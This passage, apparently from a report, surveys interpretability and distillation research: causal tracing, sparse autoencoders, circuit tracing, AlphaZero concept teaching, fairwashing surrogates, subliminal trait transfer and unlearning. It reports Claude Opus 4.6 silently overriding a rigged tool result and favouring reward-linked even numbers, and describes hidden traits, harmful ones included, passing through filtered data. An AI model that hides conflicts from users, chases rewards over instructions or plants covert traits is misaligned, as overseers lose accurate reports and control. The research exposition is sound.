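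### Where does a model keep a fact?

A probe can find information at some layer without showing which weights put it there. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau, Andonian and Belinkov searched for those weights with a method they called causal tracing. They gave a model a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completed with "Seattle", and saved all the activations. They then added random noise to the numbers representing "The Space Needle" and ran the model again, and it no longer predicted "Seattle". They repeated the noisy run many times, restoring a few of the saved activations each time, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back.

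The output is a map of the layers and tokens that matter for one fact. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. The MLP resembles a much larger version of the two-unit credit network. The map pointed to the MLPs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Meng and colleagues tested this by changing one weight matrix in that region so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. After edits like this, the model largely gave the new answer to reworded questions and did not change its answers about other landmarks.

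If each fact were stored in a specific place in the network, an owner could in principle go through those places and write out what is stored in each. Hase, Bansal, Kim and Ghandeharioun tested this idea in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) by comparing, for each fact, where tracing located it and where editing worked. The tracing results barely helped predict which layer was best to edit, and edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little. A successful edit shows that a change in that layer can override the old answer, but not that the old answer was stored there.

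Researchers can still edit individual facts, but recent work describes storage as spread out. Merullo and colleagues suspected that memorised text is stored this way. Gao and colleagues say one drawback of keeping knowledge in weights is that facts are hard to update without side effects.

### Why facts resist being cut out

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as the presence of a clown in a picture. People can't identify a model's features by watching individual units, and the usual explanation is superposition. According to *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), this happens because a model encodes more features than it has dimensions.

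Suppose a layer has two activations and must represent three concepts: boats, taxes and music. It can give them three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for boats, (−0.5, 0.87) for taxes and (−0.5, −0.87) for music. A later layer computes a concept's score by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the concept's direction, adding the results and replacing a negative total with 0. For a text about boats, the activations are (1, 0), so boats scores 1 and the others get −0.5, which becomes 0. This works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together. If a text is about taxing boats, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and both concepts score only 0.5.

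If an engineer sets the first activation to zero to remove the boats feature, that feature disappears, but the taxes and music features each fall from 1 to 0.75 because they also depend on that activation. In a model with thousands of dimensions and many more features, removing what supports one fact will damage others in ways that are hard to predict. For the same reason, an owner cannot hand over one block of weights as "the medical knowledge" and keep the rest.

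### Sparse autoencoders

Directions that overlap can still be separated if only a few of them are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that researchers train to do this. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give its general form. It converts the activations *h* into a much longer list *f* and then tries to rebuild *h* from that list:

f = φ(W₁h + b₁)

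ĥ = W₂f + b₂

In a common version, φ replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts the W's and b's to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared difference between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second adds up the entries of *f*, so training pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. Each entry of *f* is a feature, and the matching column of W₂ is its direction in the space of activations.

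The features in the resulting dictionary have no labels. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes, a person or another model then looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and labels it with what they have in common. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses dictionaries of 163,840 features for each layer of the Qwen-3 models, which would require almost five million labels in a model with 30 layers. Some features have no good label because, as *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) notes, not all of them correspond to interpretable concepts.

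Researchers test a sparse autoencoder by how accurately it rebuilds the activations, and test a feature's label by strengthening or suppressing the feature to see whether the output changes to match. Ladner and Althoff object that the first test normally uses ordinary text. In their experiments on five families of open models, replacing a word with a synonym could change which features were most active. In one example, a small rewording changed the features an auditor would have read from ones about cultivating a pathogen to ones about workplace culture. They acknowledge that part of this instability may come from the model itself, since a paraphrase can also change its predictions. They also argue more generally that the features belong to an approximation of the model, so an auditor who reads them depends on how accurate that approximation is.

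A list of a model's features also doesn't show which facts the model has learned. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge shows that the model distinguishes the bridge from other things, but not whether it has learned that the bridge is in San Francisco. To find that out, a researcher has to see how the feature affects the rest of the calculation.

### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing follows features through the network and produces a graph for one prompt. The nodes are features, and the arrows show how strongly each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. Some versions use transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input, so they approximate a step of the calculation instead of a single state.

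In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) examined how Claude Opus 4.6, a large language model from their company, Anthropic, handled a wrong result from a tool. They gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. In a graph of the model's internal features, a feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model was still reading the problem, and it outweighed an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's result. The model had worked out the answer before it used the tool and relied on its own answer.

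The graph shows what produced a particular answer, which is close to the kind of reason a rejected loan applicant wants. Researchers can test it by switching off a feature in the graph and checking whether the answer changes as the arrows indicate. But each graph covers only one prompt, and Ladner and Althoff note that methods for tracing the original network do not yet scale to the largest models. Researchers therefore trace a version in which stand-ins replace the MLPs, so the graph is only as reliable as the stand-ins.

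### Descriptions in words

Researchers have also trained language models to describe activations, including activation oracles, which answer questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains an oracle on activations whose content the researchers already know, for instance by asking it to guess the neighbouring words or answer questions about the model's instructions. The tests deliberately use different tasks, such as recovering biographical facts that the researchers had taught the model. However, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes selective blind spots, where an oracle fails to put a particular concept into words.

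Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid the need for known answers with a natural language autoencoder. A first model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short English text. A second model, the reconstructor, sees only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for a close match, which they report as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

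Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For three Claude models, the pairs reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score well without being true or even readable. Two models could in theory develop a private code, so the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled them and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which suggests that the ordinary meaning carries most of the information. In another test, when the model was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted the difference back into activations and added it to the model's own. About half the time, the poem then ended differently, most often with "mouse" or "house".

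The descriptions have helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions showed it treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

Individual statements are much less reliable. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a specific chronicle that the text did not mention. Statements were more often right when they described the general theme rather than giving names or quotations, and when they recurred over several tokens. Researchers can check claims about the input against the text itself, but they have no such text for claims about what the model suspects or intends. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language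 Autoencoders* (2026) adds that training compares each description with a single activation, so it does not favour descriptions that rule out other possible accounts.

The computation required also limits how much of a transcript can be described. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

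### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The strongest evidence that people can extract new knowledge from a network comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lacked, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

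They could not use ordinary probes, because nobody can label examples of an unknown concept. Instead they used AlphaZero's own preferences. Before it moves, the program explores many possible continuations and prefers one of them. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference and that it corresponds to a direction *v* among the activations. For each concept they looked for the *v* with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfied

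v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

where z⁺ₜ stands for the activations after t moves of the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ for those of a worse one. If the plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. To find difficult ideas, they used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.

Most of the directions they found were useless or already familiar, so they applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that could be taught. To test this, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second filter kept only directions that could be reproduced better from activations in AlphaZero's games than from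 activations in human games. It removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every thousand candidates.

Each grandmaster received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first tried the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

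| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated to that square. The extra move, which looks wasted, displaces the pawn and weakens the black king enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and still stand better. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

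The study in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, had only four participants and no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions. Schut and colleagues concede that the players may simply have learned to expect strange moves, but think this is less likely with players who always look for unusual ideas. The new puzzles may also have been easier, although it was random which puzzles came first. Some lessons also failed. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in another puzzle on the same concept afterwards.

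The preprint gives better evidence that the directions represent concepts. For known concepts from a standard set of strategy puzzles, the inequalities held in 92% of test cases at the layer where the team later searched for new concepts. Strengthening a concept's direction inside AlphaZero also made it solve more puzzles on that concept, and the effect was largest for the directions that had done best in the first test. So the network uses at least some of these directions when it chooses a move.

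The grandmasters received a set of examples. The method gives no written description of a concept, and the researchers warn that their own summaries may miss much of it. By Gao and colleagues' definition, the knowledge has become only partly explicit, because a person can learn and test it but nobody can yet state it with its conditions. Chess was also a favourable case. AlphaZero's search supplied the pairs of good and bad plans, and its moves served as the answer key, whereas a credit model or a chatbot has nothing equivalent.

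### How much of a large model can these tools explain?

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) is some of the most complete work from that year, but it studies a very small model. It analyzes the weights rather than the activations, splitting all 24 weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million weights into 38,912 simple parts. Each part responds to one pattern in its input and writes one pattern to its output. Only about 10,000 of the parts were in use. The OLMo-2 model that Merullo and colleagues studied has about a hundred times as many weights. If the number of parts in use grew in proportion, someone would have to interpret about a million of them, and commercial models can be far larger.

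Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the best recent figure for large models, 0.6 to 0.8, meaning that a description recovers 60% to 80% of the variation in one layer's activations for the texts they used. This figure does not measure how much of the model's knowledge has been read, because a rare fact may hardly affect the average and activations only show knowledge the model uses on the current text. To find everything in the weights this way, researchers would need the right text for each item, which brings back the problem of choosing questions.

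Researchers disagree about whether a full reading is achievable. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that it is, citing the rate of progress. In 2022, explaining one simple behaviour took a circuit of more than two dozen attention components, even with the MLPs left out. Newer methods find circuits orders of magnitude simpler. By retraining the sparse autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff cut the proven upper bound on its error by about 90%.

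Sceptics reply that progress on selected examples reveals little about the rest. In an older debate, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant objected that existing work failed to explain much of the models' performance. The field has not agreed on what would count as success, according to *the endgame for mechanistic interpretability*, which contrasts Leo Gao, who wants circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, with Neel Nanda, who would judge methods by their results on real models even if understanding stays partial.

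This evidence does not show that a full reading is impossible. The network's owner can see every number in it and knows every step of the calculation. It is unclear whether a complete description could be short enough, and close enough to human concepts, for a person to use. Isolated facts are easier, since even an extremely long list of them could be readable. Skills may be harder, if chess champions can learn one of AlphaZero's ideas that no one can put into words. Engineering may well produce better tools for answering particular questions, which would help an auditor even without a full reading. A claim to have disclosed everything would require a way to measure completeness, which neither side of the debate has.

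### Sharing findings and checking them

All these methods need white-box access, but an owner can publish the results without releasing the weights, whether they are a probe's accuracy, a list of labelled features, a circuit graph or a set of chess puzzles. Outsiders can then read the findings but cannot repeat the measurements. For example, Schut and colleagues published the puzzles from their human experiment but not AlphaZero's code and games, which are proprietary. Outsiders can use another chess program to check whether the moves are good, but they would need access to AlphaZero to check that the moves share a direction in its activations.

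Even the behaviour behind a finding can be hard to reproduce from outside. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It usually gave an even number, and descriptions of its activations referred to the reward. The researchers report that the experiment did not appear to work through the public version of the model, which was sensitive to small technical settings.

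The code and trained verbalisers for several open models are public, so others can test the method. A verbaliser starts out as a copy of the model it describes, and the oracles in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* are lightly modified copies too, so the owner of a secret model who gave an auditor either tool would be giving away something very close to the weights. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network and would be safer to share, but it needs the model's activations as input. If the owner supplies those as well, the auditor still has to trust that they came from the model the public uses.

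## Can the knowledge be moved into another model?

A developer who cannot read a network, called the teacher, can still distil it into a second model, called the student. *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) points out that researchers use the word "distillation" in two senses. In one, the student is a model that people can read, such as a short list of rules, and is meant to explain the teacher. In the other, the student is another neural network, often a smaller one that needs less computation to run.

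### Growing a decision tree from a network's answers

A decision tree classifies a case through a series of questions. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, a program that builds such a tree from a neural network. TREPAN needs the network's training examples and the ability to query the network, but not access to its weights.

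TREPAN first replaces the correct answer for each training example with the network's answer, so that the tree learns what the network does. It then adds questions one at a time. A question can take the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?", which would take several ordinary questions to express. Most tree-building programs run short of examples in the lower branches. TREPAN makes up new cases that fit the branch and has the network classify them, so it can consider at least 1,000 cases before it settles on a question. To decide which branch to extend next, it calculates

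priority = reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the branch and fidelity is calculated on those cases alone.

Craven and Shavlik tested the program on four tasks and limited each tree to 15 questions. For comparison, they built trees directly from the data with C4.5, a standard program.

| Task | Network accuracy | Accuracy of C4.5 tree | Accuracy of TREPAN tree | TREPAN's fidelity to the network |
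|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The trees that learned from a network were more accurate than the trees that learned from the data alone, so some of what the network had learned did transfer. They were also short, with TREPAN's trees for protein-coding DNA averaging 10 questions, compared with 155 for C4.5's. The promoter result is odd because the tree predicted promoters slightly better (87.6% correct) than it reproduced the network's answers (85.7% agreement). The networks were very small, with at most 40 hidden units.

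Some models can be translated exactly into another model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites a 2020 result by Vidal and Schiffer that any ensemble of decision trees, including the boosted trees many lenders use, can be converted into a single tree that gives the same answer for every input. The smallest such tree may still be far too large to read. Checking whether a given tree matches a given ensemble is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. An owner's claim to have published an exact translation may therefore be hard to check.

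A readable student model can also replace its teacher. *Active Feature Acquisition for Cost-Efficient Temporal Prediction with Reduced Participant Burden* (2026) starts with a neural network that decides which measurements to collect from participants at each stage of a study. It distils the network into one shallow tree per stage, which researchers can follow by hand, print in the study protocol and amend. Once the trees make the decisions, there is no hidden model for them to misdescribe. It is more common, but riskier, to let the network keep making the decisions and use the tree only as a surrogate model to explain them.

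### What a fidelity figure leaves out

For a surrogate *s*, a model *m* and a set of N cases, fidelity is

fidelity = (1/N) Σ 1[s(x) = m(x)]

where 1[…] counts 1 if the two give the same answer for case x and 0 if they do not. Every case counts equally, so the figure can hide a group for which the surrogate is nearly useless.

Suppose a bank publishes a short decision tree to explain its credit model. The tree agrees with the model on 9,600 of 10,000 applicants, so its fidelity is 96%. But 300 of the 400 disagreements fall among the 500 applicants with short credit histories. The tree agrees with the model on only 40% of those applicants, compared with 98.9% of the other 9,500. The overall fidelity figure doesn't show that, for applicants with short credit histories, the tree predicts the model's decisions less accurately than a coin toss would.

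TREPAN's priority rule has the same weakness, because it measures how many errors a branch contributes to the total. A branch with 100 of the 10,000 applicants, all of them misdescribed, scores 0.01, and so does a branch with 9,500 applicants, 100 of them misdescribed. If the tree has room for only one more question, the rule gives both branches equal priority, even though the tree misdescribes everyone in the small branch and only about 1% of the applicants in the large one.

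A surrogate can also match a model closely without keeping what made the model accurate. *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted a straight-line formula to a network that predicts medical insurance costs. The formula matched the network's predictions closely, with an agreement score of about 0.92, but it predicted the actual costs less accurately than the network did. The small part it missed may reflect something the network had learned that a straight line cannot express.

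### Fairwashing

An owner can also choose which errors the surrogate makes. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical company whose customers complain of discrimination and ask how its model reached its decisions. The company searches for a readable surrogate that agrees with most of the model's decisions but looks fairer, and hands that over.

The search program, LaundryML, lists many short sets of if-then rules and looks for ones with a low value of

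(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ × K

Error is the share of complainants for whom the rules and the model give different predictions, and K is the number of rules. Unfairness is the gap between two groups, such as men and women, in the share who get the favourable prediction. A higher β gives more weight to looking fair and less to describing the model.

Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on two public datasets, with a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) as the unfair model. They picked the rule list with the highest fidelity among those at most half as unfair as the model.

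| Dataset | Model's unfairness | Surrogate's unfairness | Surrogate's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 (gap between men and women) | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending (gap between white and black defendants) | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

The surrogate also hid the model's use of gender from an automatic auditing tool. In the income data, the tool ranked gender as the second most important factor in the model but the least important in the surrogate. Making a single decision look fair was even easier. For each of the 2,634 rejected women they examined, the researchers found rules that agreed with her rejection while treating men and women with similar records exactly alike.

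High fidelity offers little protection because a surrogate can hide much of the gap between two groups by mislabelling a few people. Suppose a model approves 1,500 of 5,000 men (30%) and 850 of 5,000 women (17%), a gap of 13 points. A surrogate that labels 200 of the approved men as refused and 160 of the refused women as approved shows rates of 26% and 20.2%, a gap of 5.8 points. Its fidelity is still 96.4%, because it mislabels only 360 of the 10,000 people. With two groups of equal size, a surrogate with 90% fidelity can hide a gap of up to 20 points.

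In the 2019 experiments, the fidelity of the laundered explanations tended to drop slightly on people outside the complaining group, which might have exposed the company. But some of the same researchers later found that such explanations can also work for later decisions about other people, and even for other models (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*). They propose calculating how fair and how unfair a surrogate can look while keeping high fidelity. If that range is wide, a single fair-looking surrogate is very weak evidence that the original model is fair.

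### Should anyone explain a black box?

Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that using a surrogate to explain a model is a mistake when decisions have serious consequences, because such explanations "must be wrong". A surrogate that matched the model perfectly could replace it. Any other surrogate misdescribes some cases, and the person reading the explanation cannot tell whether theirs is one of them. Someone who knows that a tenth of the explanations are wrong therefore has little reason to trust any particular one.

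Rudin's second objection is that even a surrogate that gave all the right answers might reach them from different information. The example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the formula, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a formula can use race to imitate a score calculated without it. Rudin would call such formulas "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and wants courts to use models that are readable from the start. Three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 inputs.

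Philosophers have replied that science does not usually demand perfect fidelity. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that scientists routinely use idealisations, deliberate simplifications such as a surface without friction, and asks how to tell these apart from deception. *Idealization and Explainable AI* similarly argues that a surrogate can be an idealised picture of a model, and a good one if it helps the people concerned understand a decision. These arguments answer the claim that any inaccuracy disqualifies an explanation, but they don't help with fairwashing, where the simplification removes what people are asking about.

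A surrogate is therefore more reliable when it answers one defined question and someone can check the answer. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for auditors who cannot query a model but have records of its scores and of what later happened to the people it scored. The auditors fit two readable models to these records, one to imitate the scores and one to predict the real outcomes. Each model adds up a separate curve for each factor, so an auditor can take the score model's curve for age, for example, and subtract the outcome model's. A positive difference means that the score treats people of that age as riskier than the records justify.

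They first tried it on scores whose workings they knew. One score predicts whether a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in clothing. The imitation, trained on about 126,000 records with 40 factors, recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and zero for everything else. In Chicago, the police had published 16 factors and said that their risk score used only eight of them. The imitation matched this account, giving weight to those eight and none to the others, which included race and sex.

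The same method gave a less clear result for COMPAS. The imitation rated African Americans as riskier, and white people as less risky, than the recorded outcomes warranted. But Tan and colleagues also devised a test for missing information, which checks whether the two readable models tend to make their largest errors on the same people. It indicated that the ProPublica data probably lack at least one important factor that COMPAS uses. Race may be standing in for that factor, which is the problem Rudin warned about. The researchers also note that the outcomes may reflect past discrimination.

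An auditor can calculate the gap between men's and women's approval rates directly from the model's decisions. A surrogate is worth building only if the auditor wants to know why the gap exists. The auditor should then measure the surrogate's fidelity for men and women separately, as well as for the whole population.

### Recovering the laws of physics

Gao and colleagues describe physics experiments in symbolic distillation, which looks for a formula that reproduces what a network computes. The formula can be shorter and more useful than the network. Researchers used this method to recover force laws from graph networks, which represent objects as points and calculate the influence between each pair. In one case they rediscovered orbital mechanics from solar system data. The result is fully explicit knowledge, because a physicist can read the equation, test it on another planet and use it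 without the network.

Extracting a formula from these networks was much easier because their design already assumed that objects act on each other in pairs, as in Newton's law, and because a short, true formula existed. Gao and colleagues found no general, validated way to extract equations or rules from large models pretrained on tables or time series. They also separate three claims that people might confuse when a formula succeeds: that it matches the network, that it describes the process that produced the data, and that it still holds after someone intervenes in that process. If only the first claim were true of a formula for loan defaults, the bank could not assume that changing a factor in the formula would change who repays.

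### Distilling one network into another

When the student is a neural network, the teacher's probabilities are often more informative than its final answers. Suppose a teacher has to name the animal in a picture and gives "cat" a raw score of 4, "dog" 2 and "car" −2. The softmax function turns raw scores z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. At T = 1, the probabilities are 87.9% for cat, 11.9% for dog and 0.2% for car. At T = 2, they are 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. These probabilities give the student more information than the label "cat" would, because they also show that the picture looks much more like a dog than a car. A higher temperature makes the smaller probabilities large enough for the student to learn from.

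Training then reduces the difference between the teacher's probabilities p and the student's q. The usual loss, which goes back to work by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean in 2015, is

L = T² × Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Softened probabilities produce smaller corrections, and the factor T² compensates for this. A student that has learned nothing gives each answer a probability of one third, so at T = 2 its loss is 4 × 0.385 = 1.54. If training moves its raw scores to 3, 2 and −1, its probabilities become 57.4%, 34.8% and 7.8%, and the loss falls to 0.16. Some methods, including *Divergence Decoding* (2026), swap p and q in the formula, and others train the student only on text the teacher generated.

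The teacher's weights do not appear in this loss, so the student can have fewer layers or a different design. Training gives the student its own weights, which means the knowledge can exist outside the original file. Rivals can use the same procedure to copy a commercial model from its answers. A smaller student may be easier to study, but its weights are no more readable than the teacher's. A low loss also does not show that the student has learned only what its training examples appear to teach.

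### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They keep only the answers that contain nothing but numbers and separators. They then train another copy of the original model, the student, on about 10,000 of these answers, without showing it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Researchers have passed on harmful behaviour in a similar way.

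One proposed explanation is that features in a network overlap, so a change that makes the word "cat" more likely may also make certain numbers slightly more likely. The teacher's lists then contain those numbers a little too often, and a student that started with the same weights can most easily imitate this by making the same internal change, which also makes "cat" more likely. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for why training on the teacher's outputs moves a student towards the teacher if both started with the same weights. They found no transfer in their experiments with models that started with different weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise reports that none of the three animal preferences tested transferred when the language models Qwen and OLMo were trained on each other's numbers.

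A shared start now looks very helpful but not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used families of small models that differ in only one or two known respects. They counted how many students came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparison student taught by an unbiased teacher did. The first four rows below are for Pythia models with 160 million weights.

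| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

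Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with random ones that matched only how often the teacher had used each number. In Pythia models, the random lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect, so much of the signal lay in how common each number was across thousands of lists, which nobody could have found by reading any one list. In OLMo models, the random lists kept only 5% to 36% of the effect.

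Researchers still disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. Nief and colleagues consider the effect a fragile by-product of LoRA, a form of training that uses less computing power by leaving the original weights unchanged and adding a small correction to them. In their tests, the effect faded when the correction was too small or too large, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the student's standing instructions. One student named wolves 50.4% of the time with the instructions it had seen in training and 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% before training. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reported meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and none for a more complicated idea such as "AI is superior to humans". However, Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia when they trained all the weights, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation.

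Other experiments have found more ways to transfer traits. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a biased model score the student's own attempts but write nothing for the student to read. Some traits still passed, though a setting that worked for one pair of traits often failed for the next. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) describe a method that plants a trait by selecting the items that fit it from an existing collection of preference data. Its effects do carry over to different models.

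### What distillation leaves behind

Distillation can also lose knowledge, sometimes on purpose. Unlearning is extra training meant to remove something from a model, such as knowledge useful for building weapons, but it often hides the knowledge without removing it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed that this knowledge can stay well hidden.

Researchers trained a language model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model of the same design on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical in both languages. Its outputs suggested that it had forgotten Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model picked up the language much faster. A third model, which started from random weights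 and was also trained to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The researchers found the same pattern with multiplication and division.

In practice, a developer has no English-only model to distill from. So Lee and colleagues applied three existing unlearning methods to the bilingual model and distilled the result into a student with random initial weights. The student behaved like its teacher but relearned Korean much more slowly. The knowledge was still in the teacher's weights, but it no longer affected the outputs much, so the student had little to copy.

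The student's quality depends on the unlearning done before distillation. One unlearning method left the arithmetic model with 62% accuracy on the addition and subtraction it was supposed to keep and 6.8% on the multiplication and division it was supposed to lose. The best method left it with 80% and 1.3%, and the resulting student was more resistant to relearning. Training a student from random weights also takes a lot of computation. A less demanding variant, which damages the old weights with noise and then repairs them by distillation, needed 60% to 80% of the computation required to retrain on filtered data. On a larger model and a test of weapons-related knowledge, this variant made relearning harder but lowered the score on a general exam by almost 5%.

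### Inspecting the student or the data instead of the teacher

An owner who wants to keep a model secret might offer auditors a distilled student instead. Lee and colleagues' experiment shows that a student with no trace of Korean could come from a teacher that can recover its Korean after a little training. Likewise, a rights holder who finds no sign of a novel in the student still knows little about whether the teacher contains it. But if the student can recite the novel and had no other access to it, the text must have come from the teacher.

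The owner might instead hand over the data that passed from teacher to student. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that such data can show little or no trace of a trait to a human reader or a language model judge. For example, a filter for the word "cat" finds nothing in lists of numbers. Testing the teacher's behaviour is not enough either. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that stated a preference at the beginning or at the end. Both groups of teachers became about equally biased, but those trained on documents with the preference at the beginning passed on much less of the bias.

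Better tools exist, but they need access to the original model. Hu, Koyejo and Potts search for an instruction that would make that model likely to produce the given lists. Their program first finds a string of numbers that works as an instruction, then has the model put it into words, and keeps the wording that best predicts the data. It named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, while seven methods of other kinds never did. It also found the trait in some datasets that had no effect on the student, so finding a trait that the teacher put into the data does not show that the student learned it. To identify what the student learned, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) compares the change in the student's weights with directions that stand for particular words in the original model. This method can identify the trait without the training data.

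The first method requires white-box access to the model that the student started from, and the second also requires the student's weight changes. Both kinds of access are easy to arrange when the starting model is public, as Qwen is. When a company distils one secret model into another, an auditor with only the data cannot run either test. The auditor should at least ask which weights the student started from, because that affects both risks. A student that starts as a copy of the teacher's base model is most likely to pick up hidden traits, while one that starts from random weights is most likely to leave suppressed knowledge behind.

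## Can a model be built with its knowledge stored separately?

Questioning, probing and distillation all start from a finished model whose knowledge is already mixed into its weights. A developer can instead design a model, before training, to store some of its knowledge outside the main weights. Several research groups have built language models this way since 2025, but in many of their designs nobody can read the separately stored part.

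### Looking things up in text

In retrieval-augmented generation, which Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020, a search program finds passages related to a question in a document store and adds them to a language model's input. Anyone can read the passages, and the operator can replace them at any time. But Feldman, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Co-LMLM* (2026) that most such methods leave the model's own knowledge largely intact. If a publisher has an article deleted from the document store, the model may still retain what it learned from the article during training.

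A nearest-neighbour language model, which Khandelwal and colleagues proposed in the same year, consults its store at every token. The store has one entry for each position in a body of text. The entry pairs a list of activations, which represents the preceding words, with the token that came next. To continue a new text, the program finds the stored activations closest to the current ones, turns the tokens attached to them into probabilities, and mixes these with the model's own:

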